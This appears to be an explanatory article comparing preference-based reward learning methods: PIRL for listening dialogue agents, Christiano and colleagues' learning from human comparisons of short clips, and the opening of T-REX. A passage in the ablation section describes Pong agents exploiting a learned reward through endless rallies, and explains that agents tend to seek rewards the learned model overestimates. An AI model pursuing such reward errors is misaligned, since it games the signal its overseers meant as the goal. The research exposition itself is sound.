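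| Transition | Initial reward | Expected count in X | Expected count in Y | Difference | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story → story | 0 | 2.08 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 0.8 |
| Story → brief reply | 1 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Brief reply → story | 0 | 0.12 | 0.72 | −0.60 | −0.3 |
| Brief reply → brief reply | 1 | 0.28 | 1.68 | −1.40 | 0.3 |

The last column shows each reward after adding half the difference, which keeps the arithmetic shorter than a full L-BFGS step would. Dialogue X now scores 3.54 and Y scores 2.02, so the pair is in the right order and stops contributing to the updates. The best act in both states has changed from a proposal to a question.

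The new reward is still strange because it penalises the move from a brief reply to a story, which a good listener would want to bring about. One pair requires only that X score higher than Y, so other pairs would have to correct the penalty.

In the example, each dialogue contains two listener acts, but the expected counts in its score add up to 4 because each act's value covers two replies. Christiano and colleagues later summed rewards instead of values, which avoids this double counting. PIRL also judges an act by how speakers usually respond. The speaker in X continued her story, but the question gets credit only for the usual 0.8 chance of that.

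PIRL also does not divide the score by the length of the dialogue, so adding the same positive number to every reward raises the scores of long dialogues more than those of short ones. If the annotators tended to prefer longer dialogues, a uniform positive reward could rank many pairs correctly while giving the agent no information about how to listen.

### The objective and the gradient

Sugiyama and colleagues set out to maximise

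$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2M} \sum_{i<j} (1 + o^{\theta}_{ij})^{\frac{1 + o^{*}_{ij}}{2}} (1 - o^{\theta}_{ij})^{\frac{1 - o^{*}_{ij}}{2}}$$

where M is the number of pairs with different ratings and oᶿᵢⱼ is the order of their scores under the learned reward, again 1 or −1. When o\*ᵢⱼ is 1, the second factor has an exponent of 0 and drops out. The first factor equals 2 if the learned order is right and 0 if it is wrong. The same happens in reverse when o\*ᵢⱼ is −1. The whole expression is therefore the share of pairs in the right order, with half a mark for a tie.

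Gradient methods cannot maximize this function directly. A small change in the rewards usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. In the example, L is 0 before the update and 1 after it, but a tiny change to any of the initial rewards would have left L at 0.

The gradient that Sugiyama and colleagues give belongs to a different function, the total shortfall over the wrong pairs:

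$$S(\theta) = \sum_{\text{wrong pairs}} o^{*}_{ij}\,(e_i^{\theta} - e_j^{\theta})$$

S is negative while any pair is in the wrong order and rises to zero when none is. The perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s, likewise learns only from the examples it misclassifies. Even for S, the gradient is exact only when γ is 1, because the 2012 conference paper includes the discount factor in the action value but omits it from the derivative.

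The substitution affects what PIRL learns. A wrong pair with ratings of 7 and 1 counts in the same way as one with ratings of 5 and 3. A correct pair has no effect, even if its scores are almost equal, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would keep pushing them apart. S can also improve without the order improving. Halving all the initial rewards in the example would reduce the shortfall from 1 to 0.5, and setting them to zero would remove it. Sugiyama and colleagues judged convergence by L, which gives the all-zero reward only half the maximum score, so the algorithm has some protection against this.

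L-BFGS is an awkward choice for this problem. It estimates a function's curvature from changes in its gradient, and implementations normally check each step against the function's value. The gradient here doesn't match L, and it changes only when a pair switches order or a different act becomes the best next choice. Sugiyama and colleagues don't explain how they handled the mismatch. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues say that this kind of all-or-nothing loss is hard to optimise and doesn't measure how badly a reward violates a preference. They give this as the reason most methods use continuous losses.

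### Training on one annotator, testing on another

Sugiyama and colleagues tested PIRL in two settings. In the first, they used all the recorded dialogues. They trained PIRL on 500 and tuned it on 300 using one annotator's ratings, then tested it on the remaining 459 using the other annotator's ratings. In the second, they used only the 711 dialogues on which the two annotators' ratings differed by no more than one point, with 300 for training, 300 for tuning and 111 for testing.

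Each training set also contained 200 of the random, lowest-rated sequences. Most training pairs probably compared one of these with a human conversation, leaving far fewer from which PIRL could learn to tell good listeners from mediocre ones. In the selected setting, the 300 tuning dialogues gave 16,768 pairs. If the 300 recorded training dialogues gave about as many, nearly four fifths of the 75,414 training pairs included a random sequence. The same calculation gives about two thirds for the setting with all the data. The random sequences didn't make the test easier, because the researchers added them only to the training data.

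They compared PIRL with two other methods:

- Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning used only the training dialogues with ratings of 4 or more, which left 113 in the first setting and 88 in the second.
- Profit sharing, an older form of reinforcement learning, took each dialogue's raw rating as the reward and distributed it among the acts that led to it.

Sugiyama and colleagues measured how well each method's scores matched the test annotator's ratings of recorded dialogues. They did not ask annotators to judge the agents' own output, because a sequence of tags without any words is hard to rate. They also took the 15 test dialogues that each method scored highest and the 15 it scored lowest, and averaged the human ratings of each group. A good method should have a high average for the first group and a low one for the second.

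| Setting | Scores from | Rank correlation | Average rating, top 15 | Average rating, bottom 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | PIRL | 0.200 | 4.66 | 3.46 |
| All data | Profit sharing | 0.069 | 4.46 | 4.13 |
| All data | Maximum entropy | −0.001 | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| All data | Other annotator | 0.211 | 4.90 | 2.86 |
| Selected | PIRL | 0.363 | 5.06 | 3.86 |
| Selected | Profit sharing | 0.218 | 4.46 | 3.40 |
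| Selected | Maximum entropy | 0.285 | 4.66 | 3.93 |
| Selected | Other annotator | 0.817 | 6.80 | 1.33 |

PIRL also ordered significantly more pairs correctly than either of the other two methods in both settings. On all the data, its correlation was 0.200, close to the 0.211 between the two annotators. Sugiyama and colleagues concluded that PIRL could serve as an evaluation simulator in place of a human rater.

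That reading is generous because the annotators' own agreement is a low benchmark. The two annotators agreed on the order of only 63.2 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. Sugiyama and colleagues had expected people to differ in their scores but agree on the order. They noted many dialogues with opposite ratings, such as 2 and 6, and more than two in five dialogues failed the one-point test for the selected setting. One annotator being harsher than the other can't explain the low agreement on order, because that would leave the order unchanged.

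On the selected data, the annotators agreed on 92.5 per cent of pairs, and PIRL's correlation of 0.363 is far below their 0.817. This comparison is too harsh on PIRL because the selection itself guaranteed high agreement between the annotators. If one annotator rates two dialogues two points apart, and the other is within one point of her on both, the second can give the dialogues the same rating but cannot reverse their order.

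PIRL was best at picking out good dialogues in both settings. But on the selected data, profit sharing was better at finding bad ones, with an average of 3.40 for its bottom 15 against PIRL's 3.86. An agent that has to avoid bad replies would need that ability too. These averages come from only 15 dialogues each and have no margins of error, so a gap of a few tenths is weak evidence that one method is better. Sugiyama and colleagues found that PIRL remained better at picking out good dialogues when they varied the number of dialogues from 5 to 30.

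The experiment can't show how much of PIRL's advantage came from using the order of the ratings. Maximum entropy was trained on less than a fifth as many dialogues as PIRL. Profit sharing used the raw scores, but it also assigned credit differently and had no lookahead. Fitting the same kind of reward once to the order and once to the scores would have been a cleaner test.

Sugiyama and colleagues also did not have anyone talk to an agent that used the learned reward, though they planned such a test, with a person behind the scenes playing part of the system. In an earlier study, Meguro and colleagues had six systems that produced sequences of tags rather than words, so they asked 16 people to write full dialogues from the tags and three judges to rate the 192 results. Without a test like these, there is evidence only that PIRL can rank conversations between people, which is easier than holding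 a conversation.

### What other methods ask of the judge

Sugiyama's annotators rated each dialogue once, before any learning began. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006), the judge has to do much more, because she compares policies repeatedly during learning. The algorithm tracks the many-sided region of reward weights that are consistent with her answers so far. It takes the corners of that region two at a time and finds the best policy for each, and the judge says which policy is better. Her answer rules out part of the region. The process ends when no further comparison would rule out any more of it.

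da Silva and colleagues tested this on three simulated rescue robots, with a formula in place of the human judge. The reward had three weights, for walking, crossing doors and using stairs, and the algorithm needed between 3 and 28 comparisons. Sugiyama and colleagues objected that asking the judge about new behaviour in every round would take too many judgments outside a simulation. For three weights the objection looks mistaken, but it holds for a problem as large as theirs. The region starts with one corner for each weight. Three weights give 3 pairs of corners, and 1,024 weights would give 523,776 before the first cut.

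The 2006 method also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that some weighted sum of the chosen features reproduces her order exactly. Under its assumptions, it guarantees a best policy for the robot that did the learning, but not for a different robot. One of the three robots, the Walker, could neither climb stairs nor open doors, so its comparisons provided almost no information about how much to penalize those actions, and its three weights were nearly equal. When another robot that could open doors used that reward, its return was −0.870, compared with the best possible −0.768.

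Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, compare actions instead of whole policies. Their algorithm simulates what happens after each available action in a state if the agent then follows its current policy. It records which action led to the better outcome and trains a model to rank the actions in any state, without learning a reward. Sugiyama and colleagues rejected this approach for dialogues because somebody would have to compare pairs of acts throughout each conversation.

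Those comparisons were computed from simulations in the 2011 experiments, not made by people. In two standard control problems, the simulator's own rewards determined which action was better. A third experiment, on simulated cancer patients, shows why one might do without a reward. Earlier researchers had assigned −60 to a patient's death, which Cheng and colleagues considered arbitrary. They counted one treatment as better only if the patient survived under it alone, or if the patient survived under both and it did at least as well on both toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise they recorded no preference. With a single reward function, they would have had to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

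The closest alternative to PIRL uses the same kind of ratings but keeps the numbers. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a judge's score for a trajectory is its return under her true reward, plus random error that averages zero. Learning the reward then becomes ordinary least-squares regression:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v_i - \theta^{\top}\mu(h_i)\big)^2$$

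Here vᵢ is the score of trajectory hᵢ, and μ(hᵢ) is its discounted total of features. The method can learn from any behaviour, good or bad. It has a closed-form solution when the features vary enough, and it doesn't need the transition probabilities to recover the reward. El Asri and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the reward is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of trajectories. Sugiyama and colleagues offer no comparable guarantee for PIRL.

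This precision depends on how the judge uses the scale. In the garden example with no discounting, if the judges' scores are 7, 5, 4 and 1, least squares puts the path 2.5 points above the mud and the door 3.5 points above the start. If the scores are 7, 6, 5 and 4, those gaps become 1 and 2 points, so their ratio changes as well as their size. PIRL discards the differences between scores, which loses useful information if they accurately reflect how much the judges care, but is right if they only reflect habits in using the scale.

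El Asri and colleagues tested their method on random decision processes with 100 states, where they could generate scores from a known reward. They rounded the scores to whole numbers and added further error. With 300 scored trajectories of random behaviour, the method did as well as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did with demonstrations that were optimal in about 60 per cent of states. With 500 trajectories, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed demonstrations that were optimal in about 80 per cent of states to match it. Scores are therefore most useful when there are many trajectories but the behaviour in them is poor.

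They then applied the method to a spoken system for arranging appointments. Users had rated 1,734 real dialogues from 1 to 10, and a model trained on those ratings scored simulated dialogues. The policy learned from 1,500 of these simulated dialogues had a predicted satisfaction of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a policy that the researchers had written by hand. It cut the average conversation from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but the measure of how well the appointment suited both sides fell by a tenth. El Asri and colleagues considered this a better compromise, since users dislike long dialogues. However, the satisfaction model was trained on ratings of one system and used to score another, and no users rated the new policy.

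Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, returned to collecting comparisons during learning, but used very few. In each round, the algorithm generates ten trajectories with its current policy, receives one preference (two in the first round), and then updates the reward and the policy. The preferences were again simulated, always favoring the trajectory with the higher true return. On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing up, the median return after 15 rounds was −211, compared with −385 for an earlier preference-based method.

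One version of the study's reward learner tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible, as PIRL does, and uses the size of the gap between returns mainly to break ties. Each fit took 80 to 150 seconds of random sampling. Another version replaces the count of satisfied preferences with a sum of the gaps, in which violations weigh double, and a standard solver finished each fit in under a tenth of a second. This version learned faster on a small grid and about as well on a bicycle-balancing task. On a pendulum task, it learned fastest at first but was not among the best by the end. In these tasks, then, counting correct pairs had no consistent benefit over using the sum, which is much easier to optimise.

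### Linear in hand-crafted features?

Seven years after PIRL, Brown and colleagues wrote that existing preference-based methods "only consider reward functions that are linear in hand-crafted features". They cited Sugiyama's 2012 work, Wirth's 2016 work and an earlier method by Akrour.

PIRL's reward is linear, with one weight for each of the 1,024 transitions. Each weight multiplies a feature that is 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise. These weights can represent any reward that depends on two successive speaker tags, so linearity adds no further restriction. The dialogue score isn't linear in the weights, because the lookahead switches acts whenever a different one becomes the best.

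The hand-crafted part of the method is the tag set, which Meguro and colleagues assembled from earlier studies of how people listen. Annotators used it to label 67,801 dialogue acts. PIRL cannot reward a pattern that the tags leave out, such as a listener remembering what the speaker said earlier. Sugiyama and colleagues recognised this limit and proposed adding a statistical model of topics.

The description fits the 2016 method less well. For problems with a finite set of states, Wirth and colleagues also used a table, which they point out is an exact representation. For continuous problems, they used bell-shaped functions centred on states and actions that the agent had visited, with 400 of them for the bicycle. They tuned the width and number of these functions for each task, but did not have to decide which aspects of the behaviour might matter. The reward is linear in these functions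 but nonlinear in the states. The survey also lists two methods, from 2014 and 2015, that fitted decision trees and Gaussian processes to preferences, although these score whole trajectories rather than single steps.

Brown and colleagues were right about the practical limitation. A table works only for a short list of states, and bell-shaped functions centred on a few hundred samples cannot cover the space of possible video frames. Neither could have been used to learn a reward from the screen of an Atari game, which Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 with a neural network.

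## How did Christiano and colleagues learn a reward from comparisons of short clips?

An agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, far more than a person could watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer, and used its output as the reward for the play that nobody watched. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' play in their experiments.

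### The methods it built on

Christiano and colleagues adapted methods that Akrour's and Wilson's groups had developed for much smaller problems.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with swarm robots in mind. Because the goal concerns the whole swarm, an expert cannot write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but she can say which of two attempts is better. The robot shows her a trajectory and she compares it with the best one so far. The algorithm then updates its estimate of what she values and chooses a new policy to show her.

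APRIL sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each. A trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of those fractions, so each weight acts as a reward for time spent in that cluster. The algorithm looks for small weights that make each preferred trajectory's utility at least 1 higher than that of the trajectory it was compared with, and it penalizes any shortfall.

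APRIL chooses the next policy by estimating how good the better of the old and new trajectories would be, averaged over every set of weights that fits the expert's answers. Suppose the best trajectory so far has a utility of 3. One candidate would certainly score 3.2, while another would score 5 or 1 with equal probability. The second has a lower average, but the robot can keep the old trajectory if the new one is worse, so its value is (5 + 3)/2 = 4. APRIL therefore shows the expert the second candidate.

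Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on a car that must rock its way out of a valley and on simulated cancer treatment, using a formula in place of the expert. In both cases, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which started from an expert's demonstration.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of the judge's mistakes. In this model, the judge never errs when the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of error rises steadily to one half as the difference shrinks to zero. The algorithm needed about 2 comparisons to balance a pole on a cart, 15 to ride a simulated bicycle and 30 to solve a grid of 25 squares. On the grid, simulated users made more mistakes when the algorithm underestimated their competence, because it learned more slowly and kept showing them poor trajectories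 that were hard to tell apart.

The rewards in this earlier work were linear in their features, as Christiano and colleagues say in a longer preprint of their paper. They also call the features "hand-coded", but APRIL built its clusters automatically, and Akrour and colleagues say that the clusters require no knowledge of the task. The small size of the problems was a more serious limit. The pole has two state variables and the bicycle four, whereas an Atari screen has thousands of pixels.

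In both methods by Akrour's group, the judge watches whole trajectories. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short snippets instead in another 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Most snippets were 10 or 20 steps long, but on a bicycle-balancing task they ran to 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. Both snippets in a pair start from the same state. The researchers assume that the judge has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the snippet closer to what that policy would have done, as measured by the total difference in states and actions. Their algorithm infers the target policy rather than a reward.

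Wilson and colleagues also used strategies for choosing informative questions. One draws two policies that both fit the answers so far, runs them from the same state, and uses the pair as a question if their behavior differs enough. Another estimates how much each possible answer would change the probabilities assigned to different policies. In the experiments, a program that knew the target policy answered all the questions. On the valley task, 50 questions chosen by the second strategy worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but on the bicycle and a swinging two-link robot, the choice of questions made little difference.

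Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips and the idea of asking for comparisons where predictions disagree. They could not keep the shared starting state, because they had no way to put an Atari game or a simulated robot into any sensible position they chose. Their clips almost never started from the same state, so one could look better only because the agent began in a better position. They told the judges to ignore how the agent reached its starting position and decide only on what happened in the clip.

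### Acting, asking and fitting

The algorithm maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward function, and runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts. The reward network assigns a number to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. She can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
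3. A training routine adjusts the reward network to fit her answers.

The three processes run at the same time, so the agent pursues a reward that keeps changing, which would destabilize some learning algorithms. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and handle such changes better. They also tuned the bonus that rewards the simulated robots for varied actions, because a robot that settles too early on one way of moving would not explore enough when the reward changes.

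The reward network for the robots has two layers of 64 units and scores an observation and an action. The network for Atari scores the last four frames, which are shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and passed through four layers of image filters. It uses four frames because a single frame doesn't show motion, such as which way the ball in Pong is travelling.

### From a choice between clips to a reward for each step

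The algorithm stores each answer as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the clips and μ records the choice. If the judge prefers the first clip, μ(1) = 1 and μ(2) = 0. For a tie, both are one half. If she can't tell, the algorithm discards the pair. The training routine adjusts the reward network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, added up over all the stored answers. For a single answer, the loss is

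$$-\mu(1)\log p - \mu(2)\log(1 - p)$$

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the judge prefers the first clip, with each clip's return equal to the sum of its predicted rewards.

Ties also help train the network. Suppose the network gives one clip a return 2 higher than the other, and so predicts that the judge will prefer it with probability 0.88. If she answers "tie", the loss is the average of 0.13 and 2.13, or 1.13. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two returns are equal, so training moves them closer together.

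The judge never says which moment in a clip decided her choice. The loss pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the clip she picks by the same amount, and pushes down the reward of every step in the other. An Atari clip has 25 steps, and perhaps only one of them shows a brick breaking. Over thousands of comparisons, ordinary steps appear about equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so the pushes on them roughly cancel. Steps that show a brick breaking appear mostly in preferred clips, so their reward rises. The network can then give a higher reward for breaking a brick in play that no judge has seen.

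Adding the same number to every reward doesn't affect the loss, because the clips in a pair have the same length and so their returns rise by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread. Rescaling discards information about how decisive the judge is, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Careless answers

Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips grows. A person who presses the wrong key does so however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. For the two garden routes to the door, with returns of 3 and 1, the probability of choosing the clean one becomes

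$$0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.84$$

No prediction can now exceed 0.95 or fall below 0.05. The adjustment matters most when an answer contradicts a confident prediction. For example, the best and worst garden trajectories have returns of 3 and −2. If the judge picks the worse one, the plain model gives a loss of 5.0 and pushes the two returns together with a force of 0.99. With the adjustment, the loss is 2.9 and the force is only 0.11, so one accidental answer affects the reward much less. An honest answer that contradicts a confident but wrong prediction also has less effect, and several such answers may be needed to correct it.

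This is almost the opposite of the error model in *Programming by Feedback*, where the judge never errs once the gap is large enough. That model suits a careful judge whose only difficulty is telling similar trajectories apart, while the 2017 model better suits someone working through thousands of clips at a few seconds each.

### Several networks, and which clips to show

A network that fits a few hundred answers can easily memorise them. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward networks, usually three. They trained each network on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, and held back about 37 per cent of the answers to test it. They penalised large network weights, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the penalty was too strong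 for the network to learn much from the data, and a high ratio would suggest that the network was memorising the answers. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They put the networks' outputs on the same scale and averaged them to get the agent's reward.

The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network predict the judge's choice, and shows her the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three networks give the first clip in a pair probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred. Her answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, they all rate the clips about equally good, and the program is unlikely to show her that pair. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and say it would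 be better to estimate how useful each answer would be, as APRIL does.

They also asked for comparisons more often early in training. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy moving at random, as did the first 500 for Atari. After that, they asked less often as training went on, so that the judge gave most guidance early but was still answering when the agent reached new situations. On Atari, the reward network trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which kept its training data close to the agent's current behaviour.

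### Robots and Atari games

The tasks in the main experiments already had reward functions, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They compared guidance from human judges, from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and from the true reward itself. They call the program's answers synthetic.

Christiano and colleagues had to hide the reward from the agent. Many simulated robots restart as soon as they fall over, which reveals that falling matters, so the researchers replaced these early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They also removed the robots' penalty for using large forces, because a judge can't see force in a video.

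Judges compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on an average pair. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On Atari, the 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contained 275,000 steps, about 0.5 per cent of the 50 million the agent played. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one game cost about $25. They concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

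The eight robotics tasks included making simulated robots run, swim, hop and reach for a target. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although its results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward helped by rewarding robots earlier, for any behaviour that usually led to a high reward. In the published version, they add that small differences in the scale of the rewards or in the bonus for varied actions may also explain the improvement.

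Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did significantly better. The judges had been told to put standing upright first, which proved useful. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. The result is therefore better evidence that the instruction helped than that people judge better than the program.

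The seven Atari games were harder. On most of them, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300. The results differed considerably between games:

| Game | What happened |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to the true reward |
| Seaquest | Synthetic comparisons eventually came near the true reward, but learning was slower |
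| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic comparisons produced large improvements but never matched the true reward |
| Qbert | Synthetic comparisons eventually came near the true reward; with human ones, the agent failed to beat the first level |
| Enduro | Human comparisons beat the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward |

In Enduro, the driver scores by overtaking, which an agent acting at random seldom does. Synthetic answers had the same problem, because the program rated any two clips without overtaking as equally good. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the agent had something to learn from before it could pass one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert were confusing and hard to judge. They also mention ordinary errors, disagreement between contractors, and contractors who answered in bursts, so that too many labels came from one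 stage of training.

The comparison between people and the program is weak for any single task. Every human-feedback curve comes from one run, while the synthetic curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, and here the learned rewards added to the variation. A team member also provided the answers for two of the robots, and one contractor didn't follow the schedule, which disrupted the results for another robot. The finding that human answers were usually somewhat less efficient is better supported because it holds across many tasks.

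The contractors judged clips by instructions rather than by personal taste alone. For the hopping robot, they were to give first priority to moving right and use height as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm that had to reach a red dot, they were to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance over one that was near for half the clip and far for the other half. That preference constrains the shape of the reward. If the reward is minus the distance, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 are worth the same as two steps at distance 1. If it is minus the square of the distance, the steady arm gets the higher total, −2 compared with −4. These experiments therefore tested whether people could communicate a known goal through comparisons, and left open how well the method would work if each judge had their own idea of what was good.

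### A backflip

Three further experiments had no existing reward to recover. With about 900 comparisons, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them. With 800, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. Members of the team made the comparisons and then judged the results from videos.

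Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of human time, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, backward movement and the work done by the joints. It produced a less elegant backflip. A judge can recognise elegance in a clip but would struggle to put it into a formula. This is one task, and the same people judged both results, so the example only illustrates how comparisons can save effort.

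### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one by one and retrained the agents on synthetic answers.

Choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Three networks trained on overlapping data give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, and the pairs they disagree on may not be typical of the agent's behavior. Disagreement can't be measured with a single reward network, so the single-network version also had to choose its questions at random. Only a comparison with the random-question version can therefore isolate the benefit of averaging. Christiano and colleagues plot the results for the single network and for the version without a weight penalty, but do not discuss them.

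When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The labels were synthetic, so human error cannot have been the cause.

An untrained Pong player misses the ball most of the time and hardly ever scores. Early clips therefore show many lost points and few won, and a reward network can learn from them that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. Once the agent returns every ball, it is in situations that the labels didn't cover. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the network must then estimate rewards without feedback on those situations, and may estimate them too high. The agent is trained to seek high estimates, so it tends to find these errors.

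If the judge is still comparing clips when the agent starts playing long rallies, the new clips will include them. She prefers the clips in which the agent scores, so the learned reward for rallying falls relative to the reward for scoring. She can label each new kind of behaviour this way as it appears.

This correction works better for rewards that are estimated too high than for those estimated too low. Suppose the garden robot's early clips never include the door, so the network's estimate of the door's reward is only a guess. If the guess is too high, the robot goes there, the judge sees clips of it, and her answers bring the estimate down. If it is too low, the robot stays away, and more labelling can't correct the estimate until the robot reaches the door by chance. This is another reason to reward varied actions.

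Reducing the robots' clips to a single frame also hurt, because the algorithm would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same performance. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so the best length depends on how long judges take to evaluate them. Christiano and colleagues found that judges needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, their time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which time grew this way, since cutting clips further would lose information without saving much time.

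The last test replaced comparisons with scores. The program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the reward network learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. This is close to the cleaner test missing from the PIRL experiments, because the reward network and the training stayed the same and only the form of the answers changed. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the rewards varying so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had already reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

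The scores in this test were exact, so comparisons worked better than scores on the robots even without the drift and inconsistency that make human scores unreliable. But if the only problem was that the scores varied in size, rescaling them might have removed much of the advantage. El Asri and colleagues also fit scores by least squares, but they had used ratings on a fixed scale, where totals cannot vary so widely.

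### Comparison with PIRL

Both methods are based on the idea that a good reward should rank behaviour as a person would, but they differ in nearly every other design choice.

| | PIRL | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed before training | Gathered during training |
| What the judge sees | Whole dialogues | Clips of one to two seconds |
| Judgment | Rating from 1 to 7, converted into pairs | Choice between two clips, with ties |
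| Score of a dialogue or clip | Sum of action values | Sum of rewards |
| Objective | Share of pairs in the right order | Probabilistic loss |
| Reward function | Table of 1,024 numbers | Neural network |

The 2017 method sums rewards instead of action values, which makes it simpler and more flexible. The sum depends on what happened in the clip rather than on what usually happens, so the method can learn a reward without knowing the transition probabilities. The sum is also easy to differentiate, so a neural network can replace the table.

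The probabilistic loss also makes use of ties and of narrow but correct orderings, both of which PIRL ignores.

PIRL gets many pairs from each rating, whereas Christiano's judges had to judge each pair separately. Fixed data also suit conversation, because an agent that needed 70 hours of practice would have to spend them talking to a person or a convincing simulation of one.

But PIRL cannot correct its reward when an agent starts to behave in new ways. The random sequences that Sugiyama and colleagues added can help train the reward function to give nonsense a low score, but not a fluent, repetitive pattern that happens to score well. Such a pattern would be the conversational equivalent of the endless Pong rally. PIRL was not tested in live conversation, so nobody knows whether an agent would have learned one.

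Short clips work only when a second or two is enough to show whether the agent is doing well, as it usually is for a running robot. Clips of Qbert may have been too confusing to judge this way. Two turns of a conversation would rarely show whether the speaker felt heard, so someone judging the listener probably has to read the whole dialogue, as Sugiyama's annotators did.

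## Can ranked demonstrations produce a policy better than the demonstrator?

Brown and colleagues introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) in 2019. Like PIRL, it learns from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations, but it uses the neural reward function and Bradley-Terry loss of Christiano's method. It can therefore learn from video without needing new judgments while the agent trains.

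T-REX learns a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, rather than one that makes them all seem nearly optimal. An agent that maximises this reward can outperform the best demonstration.

Suppose nobody drives the garden robot along the best route. The only demonstrations are A → C → D, A → B → A and A → C → A, which a judge ranks in that order from best to worst. A → C → D ranks above A → C → A, and they differ only in the last move, so the door must be worth more than the start. A → B → A also ranks above A → C → A, and they differ only in the first move, so the path must be worth more than the mud. Any reward that satisfies both conditions makes A → B → D the best route. Its true return is 3, compared with 1 for the best demonstration.

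Without the ranking, maximum entropy would learn the opposite from these drives. Two of the three enter the mud and two return to the start, so it would give those squares the higher rewards, and the robot would follow A → C → A, the worst route.

The improvement here comes from combining the good parts of different drives. If none of the drives had reached the door, ranking them could not have shown the value of reaching it.

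### How T-REX works

T-REX learns from observations, such as video frames, without the demonstrator's actions. A neural network assigns a reward to each observation, and training adjusts the network so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher returns. T-REX produces a single reward function, while a later extension, Bayesian REX, produces a probability distribution over reward functions.

Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, which is very few for training a network on images. T-REX therefore cuts random snippets out of the demonstrations and pairs them up, labelling the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 6,000 pairs, with snippets of 50 to 100 observations. For the robot tasks, they made 5,000 pairs for each network, with snippets of 50 observations.

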